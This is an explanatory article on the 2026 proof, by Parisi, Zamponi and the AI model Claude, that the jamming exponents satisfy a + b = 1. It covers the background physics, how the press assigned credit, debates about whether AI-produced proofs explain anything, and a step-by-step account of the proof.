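# Proof, explanation and credit in the 2026 jamming proof by Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and Claude

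## The jamming problem and the events of June and July 2026

Jamming is the transition at which a disordered collection of particles, such as sand or foam, becomes rigid as its density rises. In June 2026 Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi, two theoretical physicists at the Sapienza University of Rome, posted a proof of an equation from the theory of jamming, a + b = 1. They and three colleagues had noticed the equation in numerical results more than ten years earlier but had not been able to prove it. The proof came out of a conversation with Claude, an AI model from the US company Anthropic. In *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (2026), Parisi and Zamponi wrote that the model "essentially derived the proof by itself". Newspapers and science magazines covered the story that summer and gave quite different accounts of the division of labour.

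### Spheres in a box

In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi suggests imagining a box of tennis balls that float without weight or friction. A few balls have plenty of room and move like the molecules of a gas. Adding more balls, or inflating them, shrinks the free space until, at a critical density, every ball is held in place by its neighbours. If the balls have time to arrange themselves, they may form a regular crystal. Fast compression instead locks them into a disordered arrangement called the jammed state.

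A jammed packing of frictionless spheres is only just rigid. In d dimensions, each sphere touches 2d others on average, or six in ordinary three-dimensional space. This is the minimum needed to keep the packing stable, and physicists call such a packing isostatic. If a single contact breaks, the whole packing gains one way of deforming freely.

Near a transition of this kind many quantities follow power laws, which means that they grow or vanish as a fixed power of some other quantity. That power is the critical exponent. Exponents interest physicists because very different systems often share them, whatever the particles happen to be. Jamming has three that a simulation or an experiment can measure:

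- The gap exponent α describes pairs of spheres that almost touch. If D is the diameter of a sphere and r the distance between two centres, the density of such pairs grows as (r − D)^(−α) when the gap r − D closes.
- The force exponent θ describes weak contacts. The share of contacts that carry a small force f falls off as f^θ.
- The cage exponent κ describes the last bit of freedom before jamming. Each sphere still rattles in a cage of neighbours, and its mean square displacement shrinks as p^(−κ) when the pressure p rises.

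### What a, b and c measure

Nobody can solve the equations for three-dimensional spheres exactly. The usual workaround is to let the number of dimensions go to infinity, where each sphere has so many neighbours that averaging over them becomes exact. Patrick Charbonneau, Jorge Kurchan, Parisi, Pierfrancesco Urbani and Zamponi took this approach in *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension III*, which appeared as a preprint in 2013 and in a journal in 2014.

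They built it on full replica symmetry breaking (fullRSB), a method Parisi devised around 1980 for disordered magnets, which applies to systems whose possible states form an endless hierarchy. In the team's shorter account, *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (2014), each stable state of a glass is a basin in a landscape, and deep in the glass the basin breaks up into smaller basins, which break up again, and so on. A simpler version of the method, with one level of hierarchy, had already failed at jamming because it gave κ = 1, while simulations pointed to about 1.5. It also wrongly described jammed packings as perfectly stable. In the fullRSB solution, every state is exactly at the edge of instability, which physicists call marginal stability.

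The exponents a, b and c are internal to this theory, and experimenters cannot measure them directly in a packing. They describe the shape of a function of two variables, y and h. The variable y measures depth in the hierarchy and runs to infinity at jamming. The variable h is a rescaled distance between spheres, whose negative values come to describe contact forces and whose positive values come to describe gaps. As y grows, the function develops a tall peak at negative h, with a height that grows as y^c and a width that shrinks as y^(−c). At positive h, the function stays finite. These two regions are separated by a narrow window around h = 0, where the function grows as y^a. The width of this window shrinks as y^(−b).

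The physical exponents follow because the solutions in the three regions must match where the regions meet. Towards positive h, the function in the window behaves as y^a (h y^b)^(−α). It must match a function that does not depend on y, so the powers of y cancel and a = bα. The same reasoning on the other side gives θ = (c − a)/(b − c), and the cage exponent is κ = 1 + c.

Three conditions then fix the three numbers. The equations have a non-trivial solution in the window only if b = (1 + c)/2, which the team derived analytically. For any given c, only one value of a gives a solution that joins correctly on both sides. An integral condition that expresses marginal stability determines c. Charbonneau and colleagues computed the following values numerically, with an error below one unit in the last digit.

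| Exponent | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | growth of the function inside the window | 0.29213 |
| b | narrowing of the window | 0.70787 |
| c | growth of the peak beside the window | 0.41574 |
| α | pile-up of spheres that almost touch | 0.41269 |
| θ | scarcity of weak contact forces | 0.42311 |
| κ | shrinking of the cage with pressure | 1.41574 |

The values b = 0.70787 and c = 0.41574 satisfy the required relation b = (1 + c)/2. The values a = 0.29213 and b = 0.70787 also add up to 1.00000. The team reported that a + b = 1 held to arbitrary numerical precision, but that they could not prove it.

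The set-up does not automatically make the exponents a and b add up to 1. The team had first worked on a toy version of the equations that leaves c free, where c = 0.5 gives b = 0.75 and a = 0.38923, a sum of about 1.14. In the full equations too, each c has its own a, and the sum is 1 only at the c that marginal stability selects. The identity therefore links two conditions that look unrelated, and it is not obvious from either one.

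### Wyart's relation

The identity mattered because of what follows from it. If a = 1 − b and c = 2b − 1, the formula for θ becomes (3b − 2)/(1 − b). Adding 2 gives b/(1 − b), which is b/a, or 1/α. Hence

α = 1/(2 + θ).

The published values satisfy this relation, since 1/2.42311 is 0.41269. The relation means that the abundance of tiny gaps in a packing determines the scarcity of weak forces, and vice versa.

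Matthieu Wyart had already derived the same relation without using replicas or infinite dimensions. *Stability at Random Close Packing* (Wyart, 2012) starts from a thought experiment in which two touching spheres are pushed apart by a small distance s while every other contact stays closed. Since the packing is isostatic, the other spheres can respond in only one way. The push requires work proportional to s times the contact force f. But the response of the other spheres lets the packing shrink, and this gain grows as N s², where N is the number of spheres. For very small s, the work required is larger than the gain. Beyond a distance of order f/N, the gain is larger, and the packing can collapse into a denser one unless some other pair of spheres comes into contact first and blocks the motion.

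Weak contacts can therefore destabilize the packing, while small gaps help stabilize it. Wyart estimated that the weakest force in a packing of N spheres is of order N^(−1/(1+θ)), which makes the dangerous distance of order N^(−(2+θ)/(1+θ)). He estimated the smallest gap to be of order N^(−1/(1−α)). The packing is stable only if the smallest gap closes within the dangerous distance, which requires α ≥ 1/(2 + θ).

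This is an inequality, and turning it into an equality requires a further assumption. Wyart argued that a packing that violates the bound will rearrange in large avalanches and stop once it satisfies the bound, so real packings should end up at the limit. Measurements at the time were compatible with this but too rough to settle it. Wyart and collaborators obtained a second relation, κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ), which the 2014 values also satisfy.

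Two theories thus agreed to five digits, and each had its own idea of what it means for a packing to be on the edge. In the fullRSB theory marginal stability is a property of the mathematical solution, and it concerns the space of all possible states. In Wyart's it is a property of the network of forces between the spheres. Zamponi told Physics World that the first theory is more abstract but mathematically rigorous, while the second uses more concrete physical notions and relies on some assumptions. A proof of a + b = 1 would show that, in infinite dimensions, the first kind of marginality implies the exponent relations of the second. (The converse remains open, as Parisi and Zamponi note.)

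The exponents predicted by the infinite-dimensional theory also hold surprisingly well in low dimensions. Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2014), in *Jamming Criticality Revealed by Removing Localized Buckling Excitations*, simulated packings in two, three and four dimensions, with over 16,000 spheres in each of the larger packings. The gap exponent was already known to match the theory, but the force exponent seemed not to. The mismatch came from "bucklers", spheres with the minimum of d + 1 contacts, one of them weak, which can pop back and forth without disturbing the rest of the packing. Once the team analysed the bucklers' contacts separately, the remaining forces followed the predicted θ. Bucklers become exponentially rare as d grows, which explains why they do not appear in the infinite-dimensional theory.

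Laboratory evidence also supports the theory. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental observations of marginal criticality in granular materials*, measured forces and positions in jammed layers of photoelastic disks, which reveal stress optically. They found 0.44 ± 0.02 for the force exponent and 0.43 ± 0.03 for the gap exponent, but these uncertainties are too large for a close test of an exact identity. The strongest evidence for a + b = 1 was always the numerical solution of the equations themselves. By 2026 there was little reason to doubt the identity, but physicists had not derived it.

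### From the preprint to the press

Parisi, who received half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on disordered systems, had the idea of asking an AI model. According to Physics World, the problem suited a machine because the conjecture was precise and the numerical answer already known, so that only a proof was missing. The two physicists chose Claude for its coding and mathematical reasoning.

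Claude is a large language model, a program that takes in a sequence of symbols and produces a likely continuation, using statistical regularities learned from a vast body of text. The symbols can be equations as well as words, so Claude may respond to a mathematical question with computer code, a change of variable or a whole derivation, any of which may be wrong.

Parisi and Zamponi used two versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 for the main work and Sonnet 4.6 to refine some minor steps. They first had the model study the equations numerically and write a program to check the conjecture to high precision, then asked it for a proof. Its argument relies on a well-chosen test function, which one multiplies into an equation and integrates to extract a useful relation. The conversation took 40 prompts, and Parisi and Zamponi deposited the transcript in Zenodo, a public research archive.

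The preprint is dated 2 June 2026. On 8 June the Italian newspaper Il Foglio ran a column about it, *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona* (Bucci, 2026). The headline translates as "AI proves a theorem. But it is the mathematician who explains why it works", and according to the subheading, the case reopens the debate over what "discovery" means in mathematics.

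The *Journal of Statistical Mechanics: Theory and Experiment* published the paper on 1 July. Wide coverage began the same day with *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026) on the technology site Gizmodo. The Italian site Blitz quotidiano published *Due fisici e un'intelligenza artificiale hanno risolto un problema matematico decennale* (Avico, 2026) on 5 July. Live Science followed with *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* on 16 July, and Physics World with a report on 7 August. The journal's press office, SISSA Medialab, lists further reports in Spanish, Chinese, Indonesian and Kinyarwanda. Some headlines described the puzzle as decades old, but it was about twelve years old.

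The more telling differences concern who solved the problem. In the title of the press release, a Nobel laureate "uses" Claude, as he would a tool. Avico counts three solvers, two of them human. Lee's headline refers to "Claude's solution", but in the article the physicists build a more solid proof from a suggestion full of errors. That is hard to reconcile with the preprint's remark that the model needed minimal supervision.

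Part of the disagreement is about facts, which the transcript can help settle. The rest is about what words mean, and the Il Foglio headline conflates several of them. A proof is an argument whose steps a competent reader can check. Explanation and understanding require more, since a reader can check every step and still not see why the result holds. Discovery means being the first to find something new and recognise it for what it is. An author is named on a paper and is answerable for its contents. Credit is the recognition a contributor deserves, whether or not they are named as an author.

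## What Il Foglio argued about proof and explanation

According to the headline in Il Foglio, AI proves the theorem and the mathematician explains why it works. Editors often write newspaper headlines, so this wording may not come from Enrico Bucci, who wrote the column for the series *Cattivi scienziati* ("Bad scientists"). Bucci instead opens by asking why a language model can find new mathematics at all.

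Bucci's description of the problem also fits poorly with the headline, which makes sense only if explaining a theorem takes more than proving it. Bucci writes that before June nobody had managed to prove why a + b = 1 had to be true. Avico likewise wrote that nobody had been able to explain why the two numbers always added up to one. Both writers treat a proof as the answer to a "why" question. If it is, Claude explained the result by proving it, and the mathematician has nothing left to explain.

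### Bucci's argument

Bucci's answer to the opening question has four steps:

1. A language model produces probable continuations. In everyday language, the result is a plausible sentence or story. In mathematics, it may be an intermediate lemma or a choice of test function.
2. Mathematics is an unusual language because its statements allow stricter and stricter checking. A mathematician can state a claim informally, make it technical, translate it into a formal language and have a program verify it line by line.
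3. These checks constrain what the model generates. The prompt and the definitions set the first limits, and the steps must then be consistent with one another. Bucci considers mechanical verification the strongest constraint. Text that would otherwise be merely plausible can in this way harden into a proof, provided it is correct.
4. Language models are therefore surprisingly well suited to the exploratory phase of mathematics. They do not need to perceive the world or measure anything. If a new problem is structurally close to familiar ones, they may produce a plausible move that nobody has tried there.

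The jamming proof matches this account in one detail, since its crucial idea was a choice of test function. But Bucci wrote the account with that proof in mind, so the match is weak evidence. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026), a note by the Stanford computer scientist Donald Knuth, is a harder test. It dates from three months earlier and records an AI model's search step by step, including the failures.

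### Knuth's problem

Knuth had spent several weeks on a problem for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. The problem concerns a cubic grid with m points along each edge. Arrows lead from every point to the next point in each of the three directions, and an arrow that leaves the grid re-enters on the opposite side. The task is to divide all the arrows among three closed routes so that each route visits every point exactly once. Knuth had a solution for m = 3 and wanted a general rule for every larger m.

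Knuth's friend Filip Stappers, who had already found solutions for m from 4 to 16, gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude restated it as choosing, at each point, which arrow belongs to which route. Simple formulas failed, and a brute-force search was too slow. In its fifteenth exploration, Claude sorted the points into layers by the sum of their coordinates, so that every arrow leads from one layer to the next. Computer searches then found solutions for particular grids but no general pattern, and Claude noted "Need pure math" after 25 explorations.

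Claude's next attempt nearly worked. Claude then returned to one of the earlier solutions, noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate, and used this to write a program that produced valid routes for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. This took about an hour, and Stappers had to restart Claude after errors and keep reminding it to document its progress. Stappers tested the program for every odd m up to 101, and Knuth proved that it works for all odd m.

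### Is a proof a probable continuation?

Bucci's phrase accurately describes how a model produces its output. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and the software picks one. The phrase is less informative about where the probabilities come from. Developers first train a model to predict existing text, and at that stage "probable" means roughly "likely to appear in writing of this kind". Bucci describes this stage, in which the model extracts regularities from millions of examples of mathematical reasoning.

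Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and the training makes the sequences of steps that led to correct answers more probable. The probability of a continuation then reflects which steps have tended to work, as well as what a typical text would contain. This strengthens Bucci's point about checking. The column discusses checks on text that the model has already produced, but reinforcement learning also uses checks to train the model, which is a further reason why AI has advanced quickly in mathematics.

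In 2026, Italian computer scientists argued over the same description in *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, a discussion on a mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic University of Turin. One participant objected that research had moved far beyond models that estimate the most probable word. Another message cited Knuth's note as evidence of what the models can do, and someone replied, dismissing the note as an opinion piece. This dismissal is unfair to Knuth, whose note contains a construction, test results and a proof.

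The note also shows why "continuation" can mislead. Claude wrote programs, ran them and used the results to choose its next attempt, so much of what it was continuing was new information about the problem. The jamming proof likewise came after a long numerical study. Bucci is right that a model can do mathematics without measuring the physical world, but in both cases Claude had the results of computational experiments to work from.

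None of this settles whether the model reasons. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review from the University of Bologna, treats it as an open question whether language models represent the changing logical state of an argument or only mimic it. Bucci's argument does not depend on the answer, because a proof is valid or invalid regardless of how a person or machine found it.

### How strict was the checking?

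Mathematics allows the increasingly strict checks that Bucci describes, but not every proof goes through all of them. Parisi and Zamponi checked the jamming proof by reading it, and they found inconsistencies in an early version. Bucci says they corrected these, but the paper says the model did. They do not report using mechanical verification, the strongest constraint in Bucci's argument.

Work on Knuth's problem produced a tested rule, written proofs and a formal proof. Kim Morrison, from the community around Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, had posted a formal version of Knuth's proof by 4 March, within a week of the first version of Knuth's note. The even values of m took longer. Ho Boon Suan, another friend of Knuth's, used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to find a rule for even m from 8 upwards and tested it on grids as large as m = 2000, which has 8 billion points.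 The tests made the rule very credible but did not prove it. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, then wrote a 14-page proof.

Computer-checked proofs of the even case followed. *LEAP* (2026) describes an AI system that turned a model's reconstruction of a known informal proof into more than 5,000 lines of Lean, without a person engineering the formal proof. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (2026) gives a separate proof for all m ≥ 3, also with a Lean version.

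Two months after the jamming column, Bucci pointed out the limits of even the strictest check in *What can we learn from Astra's results on the ten maths problems?* (2026). The article discusses ten results that OpenAI had announced on 1 August. OpenAI's model Astra had produced the arguments, and each proof came in a form that a program could verify. Such a program can establish that the steps follow from the premises, but it cannot determine whether an idea is new, whether the paper cites the right predecessors or whether the result matters. Within a week, mathematicians had traced important parts of two of the proofs to papers from 2016 and 2019, and OpenAI had dropped its statement that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The proofs were still valid, but the account of what Astra had discovered had to change.

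### Does closeness to known problems explain the success?

Bucci suggests that models succeed on new problems that resemble familiar ones. The jamming proof gives this some support. Its new element was the choice of test function, but using a test function is a standard technique, and Parisi and Zamponi call the general identity behind it trivial to derive.

But the two physicists also knew the standard techniques. Live Science reports that they knew the field intimately and thought they had already tried exhaustively to solve the problem. Closeness may explain why a proof was within reach, but not why Claude found one when they had not.

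Closeness is also much easier to see after the fact. A useful explanation would help predict which problems a model can solve, and Knuth's note gives reason to doubt that closeness does. The odd and even cases are worded the same except for one condition on m. Claude solved the odd case in about an hour but got stuck on the even case, and eventually it could no longer write and run its programs correctly. Another session of about four hours brought some progress but no general rule.

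In August, Bucci offered a better account, based on recombination. One of the Astra results settled whether a large family of abstract objects has a member that lacks a certain property. The proof combined elements from two earlier papers. Andreas Thom, an author of one of them, had been trying to make that strategy work since 2019 and judged Astra's combination creative. Bucci concluded that much real mathematics lies between repeating what is known and founding a new theory.

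The Monash Lens article *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* similarly describes the ability to combine ideas from different areas of mathematics as one of the models' most striking strengths. If this is right, a solution may combine familiar ideas even when the problem as a whole does not closely resemble any other.

Recombination still predicts little unless the failures are known too. In the August column, the Spanish AI researcher Senén Barro compares Astra's low reported cost, $2,000 for ten results, to the price of a winning lottery ticket, which is uninformative unless one knows how many tickets the player bought. OpenAI later released figures on attempts as well as successes for another model. Bucci (2026) reports in *OpenAI ritira tre dimostrazioni dopo un giorno* that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts,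 grouped into 372 families of results. If each family corresponds to roughly one problem, the model made publishable progress on fewer than one in ten. A theory of why models succeed would have to explain how those problems differed from the rest.

### Who proves and who explains

The idea that models suit the exploratory phase fits the earlier history of AI in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes researchers around 2024 using AI mainly to construct objects with measurable properties, such as arrangements of grid points in which no three form an isosceles triangle. Knuth's odd case fits this pattern because Claude found an object and a person proved that it had the required properties. The jamming case differs because the physicists had known the identity and its numerical values since 2014 and needed a proof.

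People found the jamming statement and Claude proved it, whereas Claude found the rule for Knuth's odd grids and Knuth proved it. Knuth's proof also shows where the rule depends on m being odd. In one part of the first route, a coordinate goes up by 2 each time the route returns to a particular layer. Counting in twos around a cycle of odd length eventually reaches every value, but around a cycle of even length it would miss half of them, and the route would close too early.

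To see how special Claude's rule was, Knuth then counted the rules of the same general form that work for every odd m above 1. He found exactly 760, including Claude's. Here the mathematician did explain why the AI's result works, as in the headline, but largely by proving it.

The even case does not fit the headline. Ho asked GPT-5.4 Pro for a rigorous proof and also for "insight on why this algorithm works". According to Knuth, the paper GPT-5.4 Pro produced contained the proof and the exposition, looked flawless and needed no editing by Ho. Parisi and Zamponi, by contrast, had asked Claude for an analytic proof. Whether the model or a person explains the proof therefore depends partly on what people ask the model to do.

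A machine-written proof can also be hard to read. Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with both GPT and Claude, found a much simpler rule for even m than Ho's. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of many cooperating AI agents, reports a 75-page draft proof for the simpler rule and a 46-page draft for the more complicated one. Both proofs must handle several exceptional cases at the edges of the grid. A simple rule therefore does not guarantee a short proof, and a reader could check every case in a long proof without seeing a single reason why the rule works.

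Some work later in 2026 did follow the headline's pattern. In October, Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Mathematics* listed an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and noted that human experts had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI by the mathematical community, gives mathematicians a responsibility to "explain and contextualize" AI-assisted results for the public (quoted in Collas 2026).

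But there is no guarantee that an explanation will follow a proof. In the October column, Bucci cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's mathematicians had not yet understood many of the 722 manuscripts. For those results, the AI had supplied the proof, as in the headline, but nobody had yet explained it.

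## How the proof works, step by step

The proof starts from two differential equations and an integral condition that Charbonneau, Parisi, Zamponi and their colleagues derived in *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension* (2013). It adds no new physics, although Live Science reports that the physicists had expected to need "entirely new physical concepts". Most of the argument is integration by parts and algebra. The harder part is the last step, where Parisi and Zamponi must show that a certain integral is not zero.

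### The equations in the window

The window around h = 0, which the exponents a and b describe, narrows like y^(−b) as y grows. Its width stays fixed in the rescaled variable t, which equals h y^b up to a constant. Negative t leads towards contacts and positive t towards gaps.

The equations involve two functions, p₁(t) and J(t). Inside the window, the function that the exponents describe has the form y^a p₁(t), so p₁ gives its shape. p₁ comes from a probability, so it is positive. J comes from a second quantity in the theory, which is close to a downward parabola at negative h and to zero at positive h. J gives the shape of the small correction to these two pieces, and it falls from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right.

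Let H be the step function that equals 1 for negative t and 0 for positive t. (Parisi and Zamponi write θ for it, but θ is also their symbol for the force exponent.) With primes for derivatives, the equations are

(c/2) J″ = (cH − b) t J′ + J − H + (c²/4) (J′)²

(c/2) p₁″ = (a − cH) p₁ + (b − cH) t p₁′ − (c²/2) (p₁ J′)′

The first equation contains only J. The second is linear in p₁. To match the regions on both sides of the window, p₁ must grow as |t|^θ on the far left and fall as t^(−α) on the far right. For a given c, a positive p₁ can do both for only one value of a. Charbonneau and colleagues found that value numerically by repeatedly halving an interval that contained it.

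The relation b = (1 + c)/2 comes from diffusion. In the original variables, a profile spreads along h by diffusion as y changes, with a diffusion coefficient that falls as y^(−c−2). Over a range of depths comparable to y, the square of the distance it spreads is of order y^(−c−1), so the distance is of order y^(−(1+c)/2). This distance is the width of the window, y^(−b).

The proof works mainly with a third function, built from J:

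f = H + (c/2) J″

At t = 0 the step H drops by 1 while (c/2)J″ jumps up by 1, so f has no jump. Parisi and Zamponi check that the first two derivatives of f have no jumps either. The function f is a smoothed version of the step that tends to 1 on the far left and to 0 on the far right, in both cases faster than any exponential.

Differentiating the equation for J twice gives an equation for f. The terms without f′ combine into c(f − H)(f + H − 1), where the relation 2b = 1 + c has already simplified the coefficients. Since H is always 0 or 1, H² equals H, and when one multiplies out the brackets every H disappears. What remains is

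(c/2) f″ = −c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′ f′ − (b − cH) t f′

### Multiplying by a test function

The equation for p₁ holds at every t. One can therefore move all its terms to one side, multiply them by any function ξ(t) and integrate over all t, and the result is still zero. Integration by parts then moves the derivatives from p₁ to ξ. The boundary terms vanish as long as ξ dies away quickly at both ends. The derivative of H is an infinitely narrow spike at t = 0, but it always comes multiplied by t, which is zero there. The result is

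∫ p₁ [ (c/2) ξ″ + (b − a) ξ + (b − cH) t ξ′ − (c²/2) J′ ξ′ ] dt = 0

This holds for every suitable ξ, so it gives infinitely many correct equations, most of them useless. The proof depends on choosing a ξ that gives a useful one.

The choice in the proof is ξ = f(1 − f). It is zero at both ends because f tends to 1 on one side and to 0 on the other. Its derivatives are ξ′ = (1 − 2f) f′ and ξ″ = (1 − 2f) f″ − 2(f′)². Replacing f″ with the help of the equation for f gives

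(c/2) ξ″ = (1 − 2f) [ −c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′ f′ − (b − cH) t f′ ] − c (f′)²

Two cancellations follow. Since (1 − 2f) f′ is ξ′, the term with J′ in the square brackets equals (c²/2) J′ ξ′, and the last term of the integral identity removes it. The term with t equals −(b − cH) t ξ′, and the matching term with the opposite sign removes that too. J and H have now gone from the integrand, except in so far as f contains them:

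∫ p₁ [ (b − a − c) f(1 − f) + 2c f²(1 − f) − c (f′)² ] dt = 0

Three integrals appear here:

- K = ∫ p₁ f(1 − f) dt
- N = ∫ p₁ f²(1 − f) dt
- D = ∫ p₁ (f′)² dt

Because b = (1 + c)/2, the difference b − c equals 1 − b. The equation therefore becomes

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b) K

or, if K is not zero,

a + b − 1 = c(2N − D)/K

In this form, the left side is the difference between the sum of the exponents and 1. It is zero exactly when D = 2N.

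The toy version of the equations, which leaves c free, shows roughly how the sum varies. In that version, Charbonneau and colleagues found a = 0.29110 for c = 0.4, where b is 0.7, so the sum is about 0.991. For c = 0.5, the sum is 1.14. The full equations give slightly smaller values of a, so their sum also starts below 1 and ends above it, crossing 1 at the value of c where D = 2N.

The two cancellations occur for any test function that depends on t only through f, say ξ = G(f). The term with (f′)² then carries the factor G″(f), which is constant only if G is quadratic. G must also vanish at f = 0 and f = 1 for the integrals to converge. The proof uses f(1 − f) because it is the only quadratic that does so, up to a constant factor. Another choice, such as f²(1 − f), also gives a correct equation, but it contains a weighted version of D about which marginal stability provides no information.

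### Marginal stability gives D = 2N

In the fullRSB theory, a number called the replicon measures how stable the solution is. It is positive for a stable solution, negative for an unstable one and zero at the edge. At jamming it is zero at every depth y of the hierarchy. As an equation,

(φ̂/2) ∫ e^h P̂(y, h) F(y, h)² dh = 1 for every y

Here φ̂ is the rescaled density, and P̂ and F are functions of y and h. Inside the window, P̂ has the shape p₁ and F becomes f(t).

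The right side does not depend on y, so the derivative of the left side with respect to y must be zero. Working out this derivative with the equations for P̂ and F gives

(γ/y) ∫ e^h P̂ (F′)² dh = 2 ∫ e^h P̂ F²(1 − F) dh

where γ(y) is a function that describes the mean square displacement of the spheres and falls as y^(−c). Both integrals receive their contributions from the window, where e^h is practically 1. Each derivative with respect to h brings a factor y^b, so the left side has an extra factor y^(2b − c − 1) compared with the right. The exponent 2b − c − 1 is zero, the powers of y cancel, and the equation reduces to D = 2N.

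Charbonneau and colleagues had used this condition to compute c. They also showed that it requires the endless hierarchy. With a finite number of levels, the solution changes only at isolated depths, so one cannot differentiate in the same way and the derivation fails.

Combining the condition with the result of the test function gives (1 − a − b) K = 0. If K is not zero, a + b = 1.

The same algebra accounts for an unpublished numerical finding. The equation for p₁ has other solutions, which change sign and so cannot represent a probability. Parisi and Zamponi had found that a + b = 1 also holds for a solution with one sign change, if it satisfies the marginal-stability condition. The equation c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b) K holds whether or not p₁ is positive, so it covers that solution too if K is not zero. They consider it likely that K is nonzero there, but prove it only for the positive solution.

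### Why K needs its own argument

K is the integral of p₁ f(1 − f). The function p₁ is strictly positive. If it touched zero at some point, its slope there would also be zero, because p₁ cannot become negative. But a linear second-order equation such as the one for p₁ has only one solution with zero value and zero slope at a point, the function that is zero everywhere, and p₁ is not that function.

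The factor f(1 − f) is positive when f lies between 0 and 1, and negative when f lies outside that range. Numerically, f stays between 0 and 1, which would satisfy many physicists. For an analytic proof, Parisi and Zamponi have to rule out values above 1 and below 0.

The upper bound follows from the maximum principle, a standard way to control a function by looking at its highest or lowest point. If f rose above 1, it would have a highest point, because it tends to 1 and 0 at the ends. At that point f′ is zero and f″ is zero or negative. The equation for f reduces there to

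(c/2) f″ = −c f(1 − f)

If f were above 1, the right side would be positive, so f″ would also be positive. This is a contradiction, so f can never exceed 1.

The same argument does not rule out negative values of f. If f fell below 0, f″ would be zero or positive at the lowest point of f, and the right side would also be positive there, so there is no contradiction. According to Parisi and Zamponi, the equation for J has a series of solutions, and in all but one of them f becomes negative somewhere. The negative stretches would contribute negatively to K and might cancel the rest. The equations in the window therefore cannot provide the lower bound by themselves, and the proof has to use the larger theory from which they came.

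That theory contains F(y, h), which exists at every depth. The calculation starts at the deepest level of the hierarchy and proceeds towards smaller y. If τ measures progress in that direction, F obeys an equation of the form

∂F/∂τ = A F″ + B F′ + C F(1 − F)

where the coefficients A and C are positive. The A term spreads F out by diffusion, the B term shifts it sideways and the C term makes it grow. An equation of this type is called a Fisher–KPP equation, after Ronald Fisher and after Andrei Kolmogorov, Ivan Petrovsky and Nikolai Piskunov, who published work on it in 1937. Fisher used it to describe how an advantageous gene spreads through a population. The growth term F(1 − F) is zero when the gene is absent and also when everyone has it, so the share of carriers never leaves the range from 0 to 1.

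Similarly, F stays between 0 and 1. At jamming it starts as an exact step, equal to 1 for negative h and 0 for positive h. If it later fell to 0 at a point where it had been positive, that point would be a minimum, so F′ would be zero, F″ would be zero or positive, and the growth term would be zero. By the equation, F could not be decreasing there, so it cannot become negative. A mirror-image argument prevents it from rising above 1. The paper only sketches this part. A full version adds a small perturbation, a routine technique for such equations, to handle the borderline case where F″ is exactly zero.

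Unlike the failed argument, this one uses the fact that F starts between 0 and 1 and has to stay there. The profile f that F approaches in the window therefore has to lie between 0 and 1 too. A solution of the equation for f alone may dip below zero, because that equation contains no information about how the profile arose.

Since f passes continuously from 1 to 0, it equals 1/2 somewhere, and f(1 − f) is positive around that point. Because f(1 − f) is never negative, K > 0 and therefore a + b = 1. Parisi and Zamponi describe f as monotone, meaning that it never rises as it goes from 1 to 0. They do not prove this, but the argument needs only continuity.

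### What follows for the exponents

After the proof only one of the exponents is independent:

- a = (1 − c)/2
- b = (1 + c)/2
- α = (1 − c)/(1 + c)
- θ = (3c − 1)/(1 − c)
- κ = 1 + c

The proof does not determine c. The value of c, 0.41574, still comes from solving the equations numerically, and nobody has a formula for it. But the identity holds exactly whatever the remaining digits of c are, so an error in c can no longer affect it.

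The Fisher–KPP equation also allows a shorter derivation, which Parisi and Zamponi do not give although their paper contains everything it needs. Consider how the integral of e^h P̂ F over h changes with y. The diffusion and sideways terms in the equation for F cancel against those in the equation for P̂, and only the growth term remains:

d/dy ∫ e^h P̂ F dh = (γ̇/γ) ∫ e^h P̂ F(1 − F) dh

where γ̇ is the derivative of γ with respect to y. Marginal stability says that the integral of e^h P̂ F² is constant. Subtracting it on the left therefore changes nothing, and the left side becomes the derivative of the same integral that stands on the right. An integral whose relative rate of change equals that of γ is proportional to γ, so it falls as y^(−c). But in the window this integral is y^(a−b) times K, up to a constant. Hence a − b = −c, which is the identity again. This version needs no special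 test function, but it still needs K to be different from zero.

### What the proof takes as given

Parisi and Zamponi list several assumptions, the most basic of which is that the fullRSB solution for hard spheres exists and is unique. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a disordered magnet. Michel Talagrand published a proof of Parisi's formula for that model in 2006, and Dmitry Panchenko later extended the theory. Nobody has carried this work over to hard spheres in infinite dimensions.

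The proof also assumes that the solution has the three-region form, with the powers y^a, y^(−b) and y^c. Charbonneau and colleagues conjectured this form in 2013, based partly on numerical solutions and partly on physical intuition. They then solved the full equations at one density, with 100 levels of hierarchy and depths up to y = 10,000, and the curves for different y approached the predicted shapes. This is good evidence for the form but does not prove it.

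A related gap is that the proof needs f to stay between 0 and 1, but the Fisher–KPP argument shows this only for F, at every depth. The function f is the limit of F in the window at very large y. A complete argument would have to show that F converges to a definite profile there, and that this profile is not trivial, as a constant would be. Parisi and Zamponi say they have not attempted this.

The two papers also differ on how many solutions the equation for J has. The 2013 paper reports that the numerical method gave a unique solution for each c, while the 2026 paper states without proof that there is a series of them. This difference does not affect the result, because any solution with f between 0 and 1 gives a + b = 1, as long as p₁ is positive and D = 2N.

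### What kind of proof it is

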